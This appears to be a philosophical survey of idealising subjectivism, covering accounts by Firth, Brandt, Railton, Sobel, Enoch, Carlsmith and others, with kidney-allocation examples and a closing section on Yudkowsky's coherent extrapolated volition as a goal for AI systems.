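| Account | False beliefs | Unfamiliarity with an option | Favouritism | Incoherent desires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Brandt | as far as available evidence allows | yes | only if the facts weaken it | only if the facts weaken them |
| Lewis | those about what the option is like | yes | only if imagination weakens it | only if imagination weakens them |
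| Railton | yes | yes | only if the facts weaken it | only mistakes about means |
| Smith | yes | yes | only if it clashes with other desires | yes |

### Advice and example

Once we have defined an ideal version of a person, we still have to decide what to ask that version. Suppose a woman arrives in a strange city. She would benefit from a map, but a version of her who knew everything would have no use for one. If what is good for her is whatever her ideal self would want for itself, we would wrongly conclude that the map isn't good for her.

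Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. It means defining something by what would be true under certain conditions when those conditions would change the thing being defined. According to *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton worded his account to avoid it. He asks the ideal person "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's actual circumstances, rather than what he wants for himself. The woman's ideal self, thinking about someone who doesn't know the streets, would want her to want a map.

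Smith calls the two approaches the example model and the advice model. People should do what their ideal selves would do on the example model, and what their ideal selves would advise them to do on the advice model. Smith illustrates the difference with a case that Jurjako retells, in which a squash player has lost so badly that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A perfectly rational loser would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual loser walks over, he may well hit his opponent. His ideal self knows this and would advise him to leave the court politely.

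The advice model also handles weakness of will better. An ideal version of the dialysis patient could keep a full jug by the bed and drink only one glass from it, but he would advise the actual patient not to keep a jug there. Survey wording can easily obscure this difference. People asked "What would you choose if you knew everything and had perfect self-control?" are being asked what their ideal selves would do, which could be bad advice for their actual selves.

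### Enoch's watch

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues that subjectivists have no good reason to idealise. He begins with someone who wants to know the time. She should look at a watch with a charged battery, because the time doesn't depend on what any watch shows, and a well-maintained watch is more likely to be right. Now suppose her watch determined the time, so that if its hands stopped at ten past three, it would be ten past three. She would no longer have this reason to replace the battery, because whatever the watch showed would be correct.

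Realists think that value is independent of what people want, so they can justify idealisation by arguing that informed and careful people are probably better at detecting value. Subjectivists can't use this argument, because they think that preferences make things valuable. On their view, there is no independent value for ignorant preferences to get wrong.

Subjectivists might answer that idealisation gives the right verdicts, such as that we shouldn't drink the petrol and should try the pineapple. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that it always does. He replies that many different theories could be built to match our verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. He also thinks that the usual motives for subjectivism favour actual preferences. Railton, for example, wrote that a view of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if that good could fail to engage him.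 Enoch says that the good has to engage the actual person. A subjectivist who starts from actual preferences and switches to ideal ones when the verdicts look wrong is making an ad hoc change to the theory.

Lewis suggested another possible answer, that subjectivists are only describing what people already do. Before taking a job in another country, a sensible person tries to imagine living there, and trusts her preference more once she has. Enoch replies by imagining an atheist who proposes that an act is religiously required if and only if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense that it is. The atheist points out that believers do consult prophets, and care about whether the prophets are in a fit state. But believers do this because they think a prophet in a fit state is good at detecting what God requires. They don't think the prophet's feeling makes the act a duty, so their practice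 doesn't support the atheist's theory. Enoch thinks that people who gather information before choosing are like the believers, since they assume that some choices really are better and that information will help to find them.

Enoch accepts that his argument doesn't defeat *revisionary* subjectivism. A revisionary subjectivist agrees that ordinary talk about value assumes independent facts, thinks that there are none, and offers a replacement that preserves as much of the old practice as possible. Trust in informed preferences could be part of what is worth preserving. As Sobel observes, this concession weakens Enoch's conclusion considerably, because Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all presented their accounts in this revisionary spirit.

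### Sobel's ice cream

Sobel thinks that even subjectivists who aren't revisionary have a good reason to idealise. He doubts that they chose full information to get the verdicts they wanted. Critics often complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want, so full information would be a strange choice for anyone seeking particular verdicts.

His positive argument starts from a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester has her rinse her mouth between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry for each, and varies the order so that the toothpaste she used that morning doesn't always spoil the same one. The tester can do all this without any idea which flavour she will like best. Nor does anyone need to believe that one flavour is really her favourite independently of which she likes. The precautions make sure that her response to the pistachio is a response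 to how it actually tastes.

So the procedure has what each option would be like to track, rather than its value. Sobel quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote of desires formed with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". Without such a forecast, a person's preference is in a sense for something she has mistaken the option for. Subjectivists think that getting something is good for a person because she wants it, so they can insist, without relying on realism, that she should want the thing itself. Ignorance is like the flat battery in Enoch's example, but it distorts a person's view of what the option is like, not of its value.

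Sobel also rejects the idea that only actual preferences connect people with their own good. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would like it has no reason to feel that it is alien to him. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and nobody thinks the visitors are betraying their true selves by forming new preferences based on the answers. If every actual desire counted, even cravings that a person disowns would have authority.

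One objection is that the taster may only be learning how to get something she wanted all along, a flavour she enjoys. If so, her basic desire stays the same, and the example doesn't show that information should change basic desires. The woman who wants to be famous is a better test. Sobel could say that she pictured the admiration but overlooked the photographers, so she wanted something other than fame as it really is. This seems right if her picture was mistaken, but it is less convincing if she knew about the photographers and wanted fame less once the scene became vivid. It is then hard to say whether the vividness revealed what she cared about or changed it.

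Enoch was not persuaded. His rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, begins with the complaint that these philosophers rarely count all of our actual responses and instead privilege some of them. His original article had asked philosophers who count only basic desires, or only those with which a person identifies, why they exclude the others. We can ask Sobel the same question. Perhaps informed desires do fit their objects better, but it doesn't follow that only desires with a good fit create value. Someone who already accepts subjectivism can easily accept this further claim. If wanting pistachio is what makes it good for a person, a desire that would vanish at the first taste seems poorly suited to creating that value. So Sobel seems to have the stronger argument about information, although he gives someone who isn't a subjectivist no reason to become one.

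### Colours and jokes

In *Response-dependence and the problem of idealization*, a chapter of his 2024 book, Jurjako instead compares reasons with colours. A red car doesn't look red at night under the orange lamps of a car park. Some philosophers and vision scientists think that being red just is looking red to normal observers in normal light. If they are right, a buyer who wants to know the car's colour still has a good reason to wait for daylight, because how the car looks then determines its colour.

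Suppose the buyer used to believe that colour was an intrinsic property of the paint, but changed her mind after reading about vision. She would still check cars in daylight. Jurjako concludes that her procedure never depended on the belief that colours are independent of observers. Enoch therefore can't argue that, because people idealise to get things right, what they are trying to get right is independent of their responses.

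The analogy explains why someone who already accepts an idealising theory should try to get into ideal conditions, but not why the theory should specify those conditions. Likewise, if the time were whatever a charged watch showed, the owner of a watch with a flat battery would have every reason to charge it, but Enoch could still ask why only charged watches determine the time.

Jurjako answers that we must distinguish between seeming to have a reason and having one, or nobody could ever be mistaken. The man with the petrol, for example, wrongly thinks he has a reason to drink it. But almost any condition on preferences would allow for mistakes. Sobel mentions an absurd view on which the preferences that count are the ones people have on Tuesdays while wearing a hat, and even that view would allow people to be mistaken at other times. Jurjako has shown that subjectivists need some standard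 of correctness, but they still need Sobel's reason, or another like it, to choose one.

His other example, from Crispin Wright, does more to answer Enoch. Hardly anyone thinks that jokes are funny whether or not they amuse anyone. Yet we discount some laughter. If a politician's witty reply depends on an ambiguity in a heckler's question, and the audience misheard the question, then the reply wasn't funny after all. So people idealise even where they don't believe in independent facts, and they do it as Sobel would expect, by counting only the laughter of people who know what they are laughing at.

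Jurjako also questions whether ordinary people believe in independent facts about morality. He cites a 2013 study by Jennifer Wright and colleagues, in which about 60% of participants classed assisted suicide, stem cell research and early abortion as moral issues, but most of them thought disagreement about these was a matter of personal opinion. Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, doubts that such studies show much. Participants who say both sides of a dispute can be right may only mean that an act is permissible in one situation and not in another, which a realist could accept. Jurjako replies that it is enough for his argument if ordinary beliefs are neutral, because Enoch then can't use them to show that our practice assumes realism.

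Other critics think the comparison with colour fails. Little changes in daily life if the redness of a car turns out to depend on our eyes, but Attila Tanyi worries that reasons may lose their authority if they turn out to depend on us, so that we would have abolished them instead of revising our account of them. Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, objects that appreciating a moral reason is a different kind of response from seeing a colour, since a responsible person appreciates a moral reason in the light of many other moral considerations. These objections are stronger against accounts of morality than against accounts of what is good for one person.

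### What this justifies besides information

Even for information, Sobel's reason supports requiring only some of what "full information" would include. A patient deciding between a transplant and staying on dialysis should know what it is like to take anti-rejection drugs every day and to live with the risk that the new kidney will fail, but she doesn't need to know the drugs' chemical formulae. Similarly, a reader who prefers one elegy to another after reading only summaries does not yet have a preference about the poems, but can form one by reading them properly.

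Sobel's argument justifies removing only some biases. Some biases distort a person's understanding of the options, as in the toothpaste example. A committee member who approves of a transplant policy under one description and rejects it under an equivalent one may be picturing two different policies, and an elicitor can correct this by giving both descriptions. Other biases remain even when a person understands the options accurately. A man may know everything about two patients and still want the kidney to go to the one who shares his religion. He wants that outcome as it really is, so Sobel's argument gives no reason to discount his preference.

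The dialysis patient doesn't lack information either. Sidgwick suspected that a person could foresee future pain accurately and still not care about it now, and Derek Parfit used such a case against subjectivism. If someone is indifferent to agony next week, even after ideal deliberation, subjectivists seem to have to say that he has no reason to avoid it. Sobel responds by adding to the procedure the principle that people should care now about what they will care about later, once they have deliberated well. He argues that this is still subjectivist because it doesn't say which things are worth caring about. That may be so, but the principle doesn't follow from the idea that preferences should be about their objects as they really are.

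The same is true of coherence. The woman with the circular holiday preferences could spend a year in each of the three cities, remember all of them perfectly, and keep the same preferences. Sobel gives internal coherence as an example of what he calls procedural idealisation, which doesn't rule out any particular object of preference in advance. The rule about Tuesdays and hats doesn't either, so he also requires a procedure to reveal what the person really cares about. Making the woman's preferences coherent would mean reversing one that she holds with full knowledge. Since reversing any of the three would do, it is hard to see how this reveals what she really cares about.

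Subjectivists could appeal to the person's own view of how she should choose. Connie Rosati has proposed that the ideal conditions must be ones the actual person would accept as authoritative, at least when she is sober and aware. If the woman dislikes having circular preferences, or the committee member is ashamed of how easily wording sways him, correcting these faults serves something they already care about. The dialysis patient would presumably welcome more self-control. But this appeal only justifies correcting the preferences of people who want to change. The man who favours patients of his own religion may be content with his preference, and on this view he could keep it.

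Firth's observer would not share that preference, because Firth removes attachments to particular people. That seems right when deciding who should get a kidney. We would discount a mother's wish that it go to her son, even if her wish was coherent and she fully understood both patients, because we think the allocation should be impartial, which is a moral judgement. Sobel avoids the problem by applying subjectivism only to what is good for people and what they have reason to do. He doesn't think anyone's attitudes, however well informed, determine what is morally right.

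## Whether idealisation gives one answer

Idealising subjectivists usually speak of what *the* fully informed version of a person would want. This assumes that a person could be fully informed about all the lives open to her, and that every fully informed version of her would want the same things. Critics have doubted both assumptions.

### Comparing whole lives

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that such accounts are unworkable, fifteen years before he defended idealisation. A person can judge some lives only by experiencing them, and experiencing one life may leave her unable to experience another as she would have lived it. She can't remove the effects of one life before trying the next, as a taster can rinse her mouth between ice creams. Sobel later gave the example of first kisses. Someone who has had many can't find out what any other kiss would have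 been like as her first.

Amnesia might solve this. The ideal version of a woman would live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all her memories at the end. A summary of the debate by the pseudonymous blogger crazy88 and a co-author lists four of Sobel's objections, two of them about amnesia. One is that suddenly remembering a life is not much like living it. If the woman was a contented nun in one life, she now remembers her faith alongside fifty lives without it, and may no longer be able to tell how good life in the convent was. The other is that the process might drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone who could stay sane through the process would be too unlike the original woman to speak for her.

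The other two objections apply even without amnesia. A person's outlook changes over time, so she has one ideal version at 30 and another at 60, and they may disagree. And an ideal version who has known perfection might see the actual person's life as we would see living with severe brain damage, and decide that the actual person would be better off dead, even if her life is a good one.

These objections share the idea that people care about things as they do partly because their knowledge and time are limited. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel as saying that the limitations removed by idealisation "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

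Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that one person could occupy all the necessary points of view, because what a life is like depends on the character of whoever lives it. A timid sailor and a reckless one experience the same storm differently, and nobody can be both at once. She also asks why anyone should obey the ideal version of themselves, which she calls an Ideal Advisor. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, reports her view that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Part of Rosati's complaint, as Beaulieu explains in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, is that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, so they can't properly address the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers by counting the person's ideals among her motives, which lets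 the accounts address that question. But her ideals may still conflict with her other motives, and someone has to decide which should take priority.

*Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) objects to Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy because the same facts can be presented in many ways, which may affect a person's desires differently. Suppose that ten in every hundred transplants fail. A patient could read that statistic, look at a chart with ten red dots, or watch a film about one of the ten patients. All three are accurate. Brandt wants her to picture the facts vividly, but the facts don't determine whether she should picture a failed transplant or a successful one. Even if she watched nine films about successes for each film about a failure, they would have to be shown in some order, which might also affect her desires.

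The choice itself can also change what a person wants. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who would prefer to be single if he married, and to be married if he stayed single. Even if he knows this, he has no stable preference by which to judge the two lives.

### Smaller comparisons and parliaments

Sobel no longer thinks his objection is fatal. Bramble's review of *From Valuing to Value*, Sobel's 2016 essay collection, describes two replies that Sobel gives in a new postscript. The first is that comparing possible futures two at a time might be enough, so nobody would need to hold every life in mind at once. The second is to avoid comparing lives altogether. We could measure how far a person's preferences are satisfied within each life, and that figure, say 74%, would determine how good the life is for her.

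Bramble doubts that pairwise comparisons would produce a detailed ranking, and they might also form a cycle. He also doubts that people can have well-informed preferences about their actual lives if they know little about the alternatives. Another drawback of the percentage is that a woman who has learned to want very little might score 90% in a life that she would have hated to foresee.

crazy88 and the co-author suggest an imaginary parliament. A computer would simulate versions of the person who start from different ages and develop along different paths, and they would vote and trade votes with one another. No member has to live more than one life, so amnesia is unnecessary, and voting deals with the many voices. The authors concede that the members might still decide that the actual person is better off dead. They also point out that no member would have the experience to compare all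 the lives, and that if most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, a parliament chosen at random would be mostly mad.

They think an imperfect parliament may be good enough because they want a technique that would let an AI system estimate what a person values. They aren't trying to define what is valuable, which would require a plausible answer in every case. This defence is reasonable if the person already has values to estimate. But if her values depend on what the parliament decides, a different parliament would give her different values, and we couldn't say that either had estimated them badly.

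The most modest reply is to require only that a person be informed about the options at hand, such as dialysis and a transplant. If some of a patient's informed versions would choose dialysis and others the transplant, we could say that neither is better for her, as with the two careers in Chang's example. This seems right for a few close choices, but if a person's informed versions disagreed about most of what matters to her, idealisation would give very little guidance.

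### Nothing to hold fixed

Carlsmith gives reasons to expect a lot of disagreement. He begins with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written the goal "maximise paperclips" into a particular part of its code. This goal is a utility function, meaning that it scores every possible outcome. The programmers can make Clippy smarter and better informed while checking that its goal stays the same. But they hardly need to idealise Clippy to learn what it values, because they can read the code.

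Carlsmith assumes that people have a tangle of desires, habits, beliefs and half-formed principles rather than a stored utility function. Idealisation is supposed to turn these into coherent values. We therefore can't test a procedure by checking that it leaves the person's values unchanged, because her values are whatever it produces. Subjectivists can't check the result against an independent truth either. Coherence isn't a sufficient test, since brain surgery could also give a confused person perfectly coherent values, and nobody would call that idealisation.

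A person's idealised self may also have values that the person finds alien. Carlsmith thinks that to have anything like full information, he would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy, and he calls this version of himself "galaxy Joe". He imagines that galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light that bounce between microscopic mirrors and compute something for which humans have no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he became galaxy Joe, but he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong.

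If a dog's mind could be enlarged in the same way, few owners would want to ask the enlarged mind whether to put the dog down. They would ask a vet how much pain the dog is in. The vet's knowledge has authority because it bears on something that already matters to the dog. Galaxy Joe can't explain how the mirrors serve anything that matters to Carlsmith now, which seems a good reason not to defer to him.

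Smaller changes raise the same problem. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on him. He now thinks that reading it would corrupt him, but if he reads it, he will think that it opened his eyes. A realist could ask which opinion is closer to the truth about altruism, but a subjectivist can't.

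Carlsmith considers testing an influence by asking whether it would have worked whatever its content. An orator who could persuade people of anything fails this test and is a suspicious source of values. But children also fail to be selective, growing attached to whichever town they grow up in, and we don't call that brainwashing. The egoist novel passes because its effect depends on its content. So the test would condemn some harmless influences and allow some that an altruist has reason to fear.

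### Who chooses the procedure?

A subjectivist could look for a procedure that is best for everyone, whatever their attitudes, and full information seems the most promising candidate. Some people defend it as a way to avoid mistakes about means, like drinking the petrol, but idealisers also want to resolve conflicts between ends. Carlsmith has more sympathy for another defence, that a fully informed person has nothing left to learn from the world, so the rest is up to her. But if people can't decide which of two ultimate aims to give up from any of the facts they now know, it is hard to see how knowing all the other facts would help.

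The fully informed person therefore needs further rules, such as one for weighing simple principles against strong intuitions when looking for reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith questions whether the balance that works in physics, where we can check results, should carry over. If physicists favour simple theories because the truth is often simple, that reason doesn't apply to a subject with no independent truth. The setting also matters. One reader of his essay pointed out that someone who reflects for centuries while the outside world is on pause has no emergencies to deal with, so she may come to care less about relieving suffering than she would in a world full of it.

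Perhaps, then, each person's actual attitudes should fix her procedure. Franklin and colleagues note that the usual requirements, such as calm reflection and freedom from pressure, themselves express preferences about preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Letting them choose their own conditions respects this, but Carlsmith finds three difficulties:

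- A person may be torn about procedures as well as about everything else. A group that disagrees about how to vote can't settle the matter by voting in the best way. Someone's choice of procedure might even depend on the weather or on breakfast.
- It is unclear why attitudes about procedures should overrule other attitudes. Suppose a woman wants a colleague to suffer and also wishes that she didn't. Both are desires, and the fact that one is about the other doesn't obviously give it more authority.
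- Nothing could count as a mistake about the procedure. If a man chose to lock in all his present beliefs before learning anything else, his choice would be beyond criticism. Yet people do sometimes reject a way of reflecting because it would make them give up something they cherish.

The natural objection to the man who locks in his beliefs is that he wouldn't choose this procedure if he were better informed, but whether that is true depends on how we idealise his attitudes. If we use the procedure he already chose, the argument is circular, and he will probably approve of the result. His approval would be very weak evidence in the procedure's favour, since a competent brainwasher can also make his victims grateful.

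If we mean some other idealisation, we need to justify that one too. Carlsmith imagines a rule that something is valuable for him if ten copies of him would want it after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. He then wonders why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or ten more to check the checkers. Any stopping point seems arbitrary, because a longer process might reveal a mistake. In practice people stop when more thought isn't worth the effort. A subjectivist who defines value by the process can't justify stopping for that reason, because the process has to be the standard itself, not a good enough approximation of it.

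### Two books in two orders

A small model shows how two versions of a person can learn the same things and finish with different values. Helen has decided to donate one of her kidneys. Her brother needs one, but a stranger would gain several more years of life from it than he would. Let w be the weight she gives to helping whoever would gain most, and 1 − w the weight she gives to loyalty. If w is above 0.5, she thinks the kidney should go to the stranger. She starts with w = 0.5.

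Helen is going to read two books. One is a treatise which argues that favouring relatives is a bias left over from evolution. The other is a memoir by a man who nursed his dying sister. The treatise raises w and the memoir lowers it. Each changes it by w(1 − w), so the change is largest when she is undecided.

If she reads the treatise first, w rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, to 0.75. The memoir then lowers it by only 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, to 0.5625. If she reads the memoir first, w falls to 0.25, and the treatise raises it only to 0.4375.

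| Order | Start | After the first book | After both | After rereading both in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatise, then memoir | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Memoir, then treatise | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

The Helen who read the treatise first would give the kidney to the stranger, while the Helen who read the memoir first would give it to her brother. Both have read and understood both books, and neither contradicts herself. The first Helen thinks the memoir is a moving description of a bias that the treatise had explained to her. The second thinks the treatise is clever but written by someone who has never loved anybody. Each is glad she read the books in the order she did and would recommend that order to a friend. If told about the other Helen, each could explain where she thinks the other went wrong.

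More reflection of the same kind moves the two Helens further apart. If both keep rereading the books in their original orders, the first gets closer to 1 and the second to 0. Averaging the two doesn't help, because the average is always 0.5, which is where Helen was when she asked for advice.

The order matters less to people who start with firmer views. Someone who starts at 0.9 ends at 0.98 or 0.96 after reading both books once, and favours the stranger either way. With endless rereading, the two orders lead to opposite extremes only for people who start between about 0.38 and 0.62. In this model, idealisation gives a single answer only to people who had nearly made up their minds, although undecided people need one most.

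The formula is invented, so the model shows only that informed and consistent people *could* diverge like this. Real readers might forget which book they read first, or read a third that changes their minds about both. But the order of presentation also affected the philosophers who judged trolley cases, and the formal model of reflective equilibrium could also reach several different end points.

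### Hoping for agreement

Carlsmith allows that all reasonable idealisation procedures might lead to much the same place if they run for long enough. Even if they don't, they may agree about some things. For example, hardly any idealised version of him would devote its life to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake by nearly all the standards he might adopt. An elicitor could use idealisation only to find answers that hardly vary between procedures, and report the other questions as open.

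Betting on convergence is reasonable for Helen, who is undecided, because if the procedures disagree there is no right answer for her to miss. But a man who has cared for his disabled brother for 20 years, and is sure that he should, has something to lose. If the procedures don't converge, he might give up a commitment he would have stood by in exchange for the result of an arbitrary procedure.

### Small steps

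Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Carlsmith that idealisation doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but thinks it is a useful rule of thumb. People who are fending off a catastrophe or fighting one another are poorly placed to work out their values. They could start by imagining a version of themselves without these pressures, and trust that version to choose the next improvement. Each version approves the small step that follows it, which is a stronger requirement than approval by the final version.

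In 2012 Christiano had sketched a more ambitious proposal for giving an AI system a precisely defined goal before anyone had worked out what the goal should contain. A person in a simulated environment would have practically unlimited computing power. He could use it to find a simulation of Earth, bring in other people to help, and take as long as they needed to decide what is valuable. The AI system's goal would be whatever they finally wrote down. Carlsmith welcomes the unusual amount of detail. But the proposal still has to start with a particular person in a particular environment, and it is hard to see how that choice could be neutral.

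Christiano concedes that small steps quickly become less useful once they have fixed the most obvious and urgent problems. After that, he says, people face hard questions about which further idealisations are best, and eventually about what is valuable. He also accepts that even the early steps involve value judgements, because different ways of idealising a person could shift the balance between conflicting desires. Helen could take either path through the books in small steps and approve of each step. Small steps make her less likely to end up as someone like galaxy Joe, but they don't settle where she should begin.

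### A temporary position

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy, suggests that idealising subjectivism might be a position to hold until we understand what morality really is. He compares it with the view that people should believe whatever an ideal version of themselves would believe about mathematics. Now that we have better accounts of mathematics, that view about mathematics looks circular and uninformative, but it might have been useful to people who were much more confused about the subject.

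Carlsmith used to reason in a similar way. If there are independent moral truths and reflection can find them, an idealiser will find them. If reflection can't find them, nobody has a better method. If there are no such truths, idealising subjectivism is correct. He is less satisfied with this argument now because it requires people to carry out their idealisation procedure, and he doubts that they have one.

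Dai's suggestion gives up the claim that idealised attitudes make things valuable. If there is an independent truth about the kidney, at most one of the two Helens has found it. People use morality partly to win status and to coordinate with one another, and Dai asks whether an ideal self should keep these motives, which the interim view doesn't settle. Carlsmith expects that a version of him who could step outside society would care less about his own status, but Dai sees no reason to imagine his own ideal self that way.

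### Letting the actual person choose

The philosopher Horne (not the psychologist who studied moral counterexamples) accepts that each person has many ideal selves. In Horne's example, an environmentalist called Greenie has three ideal selves: a marine biologist, a green-technology investor and a terrorist who blows up power stations. All three are informed and coherent, and started from Greenie's present desires. An objectivist could reject the terrorist because killing people is wrong, but a subjectivist can't do so on that ground alone.

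Horne rejects two ways to break the tie. The first is for Greenie to follow the ideal self most similar to her. But we idealised because her present views may be mistaken, so similarity to them doesn't make an ideal self a better guide. The second is to let all her ideal selves vote. Horne thinks some voting rule would probably produce a winner, but that Greenie could rarely work out the result. She also might not feel drawn to it if the voters had supported it for incompatible reasons.

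The proposal is that Greenie should do what the ideal self she would pick, if she could survey them all, would want her to do. Horne compares this to appointing a trustee, who acts in her interests without taking orders from her. Letting Greenie choose may seem odd, because she is the ignorant and inconsistent person we set out to improve, but Horne replies that she chooses only among ideal selves that already meet the requirements of information and coherence. People do something similar when they choose a role model, or turn down a powerful job because they dislike the person it would make them.

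Horne concedes that the solution works only if the actual person would respond to the candidates in a determinate way. Helen probably wouldn't, because whichever ideal self she met first, the impartial Helen or the loyal one, might persuade her before she met the other. Horne also allows that somebody could find all her ideal selves alienating, though this should be rare. The solution also allows Greenie to choose the terrorist, and Horne imagines her realising, with a rush, that this self is what she has been searching for all along.

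### Choices that nothing settles in advance

Carlsmith thinks that idealisers who look for a better and better self to obey are too passive. Suppose Helen believes she should do whatever she would do with full information. One day she has full information and asks what she should do with her kidney. Her theory implies that she should do whatever she would do in her current situation. But she would try to do what she should, so the theory only leads back to her question. She can answer it only by deciding for herself, and following the theory has given her no practice at that.

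Carlsmith himself thinks that some choices create a person's values instead of conforming to them, and that people make such choices throughout reflection, including when they decide which books to trust. He still consults imaginary advisers, though he may overrule any of them. One is a ghostly version of himself who can travel anywhere and watch how his actions affect other people. He trusts this ghost partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is. He also imagines it founding a civilisation of ghosts to work out what is valuable, and trusts them less as they become harder to understand. A friend was upset by the thought that his own ideal self might be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self, even if every procedure led to the same villain.

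If people may reject any ideal self, idealisation loses much of its purpose. It no longer provides a standard by which their present choices could be wrong, except when they are mistaken about how to get what they already want. A committee trying to discover what Helen truly values would learn only what different versions of her would say, and would have to wait for her to decide.

Carlsmith admits he hasn't worked the view out. He expects we can distinguish creative choices from arbitrary ones, such as a hungry donkey's choice between two identical bales of hay, because creative choices don't leave us indifferent. But he says that if he had to choose between the puppies and galaxy Joe's mirrors, he would still hope he wasn't making a giant mistake. He finds it puzzling that such a choice feels like one he could get wrong.

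## From one person's ideal preferences to a shared standard

Even if idealisation gave each person a single answer, a hospital would still need one rule for allocating kidneys, and its committee members' ideal selves might want different ones. Suppose Ruth's ideal self ranks three rules in the order waiting time, years of life gained, lottery. Tom's ranks them years gained, lottery, waiting time, and Maya's ranks them lottery, waiting time, years gained. Two of the three prefer waiting time to years gained, two prefer years gained to a lottery, and two prefer a lottery to waiting time. A majority vote on each pair therefore produces a cycle, even though each member's own ranking is transitive.

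If there is an independent fact about who should get the kidney, some of these ideal selves are wrong about it, and their disagreement is a reason for all three to be less confident. If ideal preferences make answers right, each member may be right about his or her own values, but there is nothing yet for the committee to be right about. We can ask Ruth whether an idealisation misrepresents her, but the committee has no opinion of its own until somebody chooses a way to combine its members' opinions, so we can't check that choice against what the committee thinks.

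### Agreement for different reasons

In his later work, Rawls hoped that people could agree on political principles without agreeing on morality as a whole. A Catholic, a Kantian and a utilitarian might all hold that race should never count in allocating kidneys. The Catholic thinks God made everyone in his image, the Kantian that persons have equal dignity, and the utilitarian that discrimination does more harm than good. Rawls called this kind of agreement an *overlapping consensus*. Each of the three reaches the principle from a separate reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls used the term *full reflective equilibrium* for the case where everyone's considered judgements affirm the same conception of justice.

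In an overlapping consensus, each group has its own moral reasons to keep the principle, whichever group is stronger. That makes it more than a truce, in which two religious groups might tolerate each other only because neither is strong enough to win, and stop once one of them is.

The idea works only where the doctrines overlap. Ruth and Tom agree about race but not about age, and their agreement about race doesn't help with the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old. Rawls also counted only *reasonable* doctrines. It is hard to see how anyone could decide which doctrines are reasonable without making a moral judgement, a problem Wright also met when he tried to describe a good judge of insensitivity.

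Other philosophers have tried to bring the public into the reflection itself. Savulescu and colleagues have used survey data. For a study of social disadvantage, Wolff and de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services for them, and revised their own theory in response. De-Shalit later suggested finding people to talk to by strolling through different parts of a city.

Baderin objects that this expects too much theory from the public. Many people have no political principles, or have several that conflict. Baderin would take only their judgements about particular cases and leave the theorising to the philosopher. This helps because a philosopher who has defended a theory for 20 years may judge every case by it, whereas most people have never heard of the theory. The philosopher may overrule the public's judgements, but one who always does so isn't seriously looking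 for an equilibrium.

The drawback is that nobody then adjusts both their judgements and their principles. Ruth began by believing that age is like race and gave this up when a colleague pointed out that everyone ages. A survey taken the day before would have recorded her belief as data. The researcher could discount it, but only Ruth could change her mind, and a survey would not prompt her to. Surveys can therefore produce a result even when people disagree, but the equilibrium is the researcher's own. Everyone who takes part would share an overlapping consensus, though they may never reach one. Interviews like those of Wolff and de-Shalit fall between the two, since researchers and interviewees can both learn from the conversation, but the researchers still write the theory.

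### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) made a far more ambitious proposal. He asked what goal programmers should give a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, if they have no right to impose their own values on everyone else. His answer was that the system should work out what people would want under better conditions and act on the wishes they would share.

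Yudkowsky calls what a person would want in this sense their *volition*. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so his volition is to have box B. Extrapolating a volition means predicting what someone would want after four kinds of change:

- *Knowing more.* Fred learns where the diamond is.
- *Thinking faster.* He sees in a moment what he would otherwise have seen after another week of thought. Yudkowsky also includes thinking better.
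- *Being more the person he wishes he were.* Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him, so it isn't part of his volition.
- *Having grown up further together with others.* The system predicts what people would think after talking to and influencing one another, and not what each would conclude alone in a padded cell.

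People's wishes also apply to the procedure. If Fred wouldn't want a certain desire to count, it doesn't.

The system then looks for *coherence*, which Yudkowsky defines as strong agreement between many people's volitions without strong opposition. He distinguishes three things that should reduce a volition's influence. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now.

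Coherence depends on how strong and clear a preference is, as well as on how many people hold it, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. It also takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling our lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. This caution is a sensible response to advisers like Carlsmith's galaxy Joe. Under it, he could veto the destruction of his mirrors but would find it much harder to have the puppies replaced.

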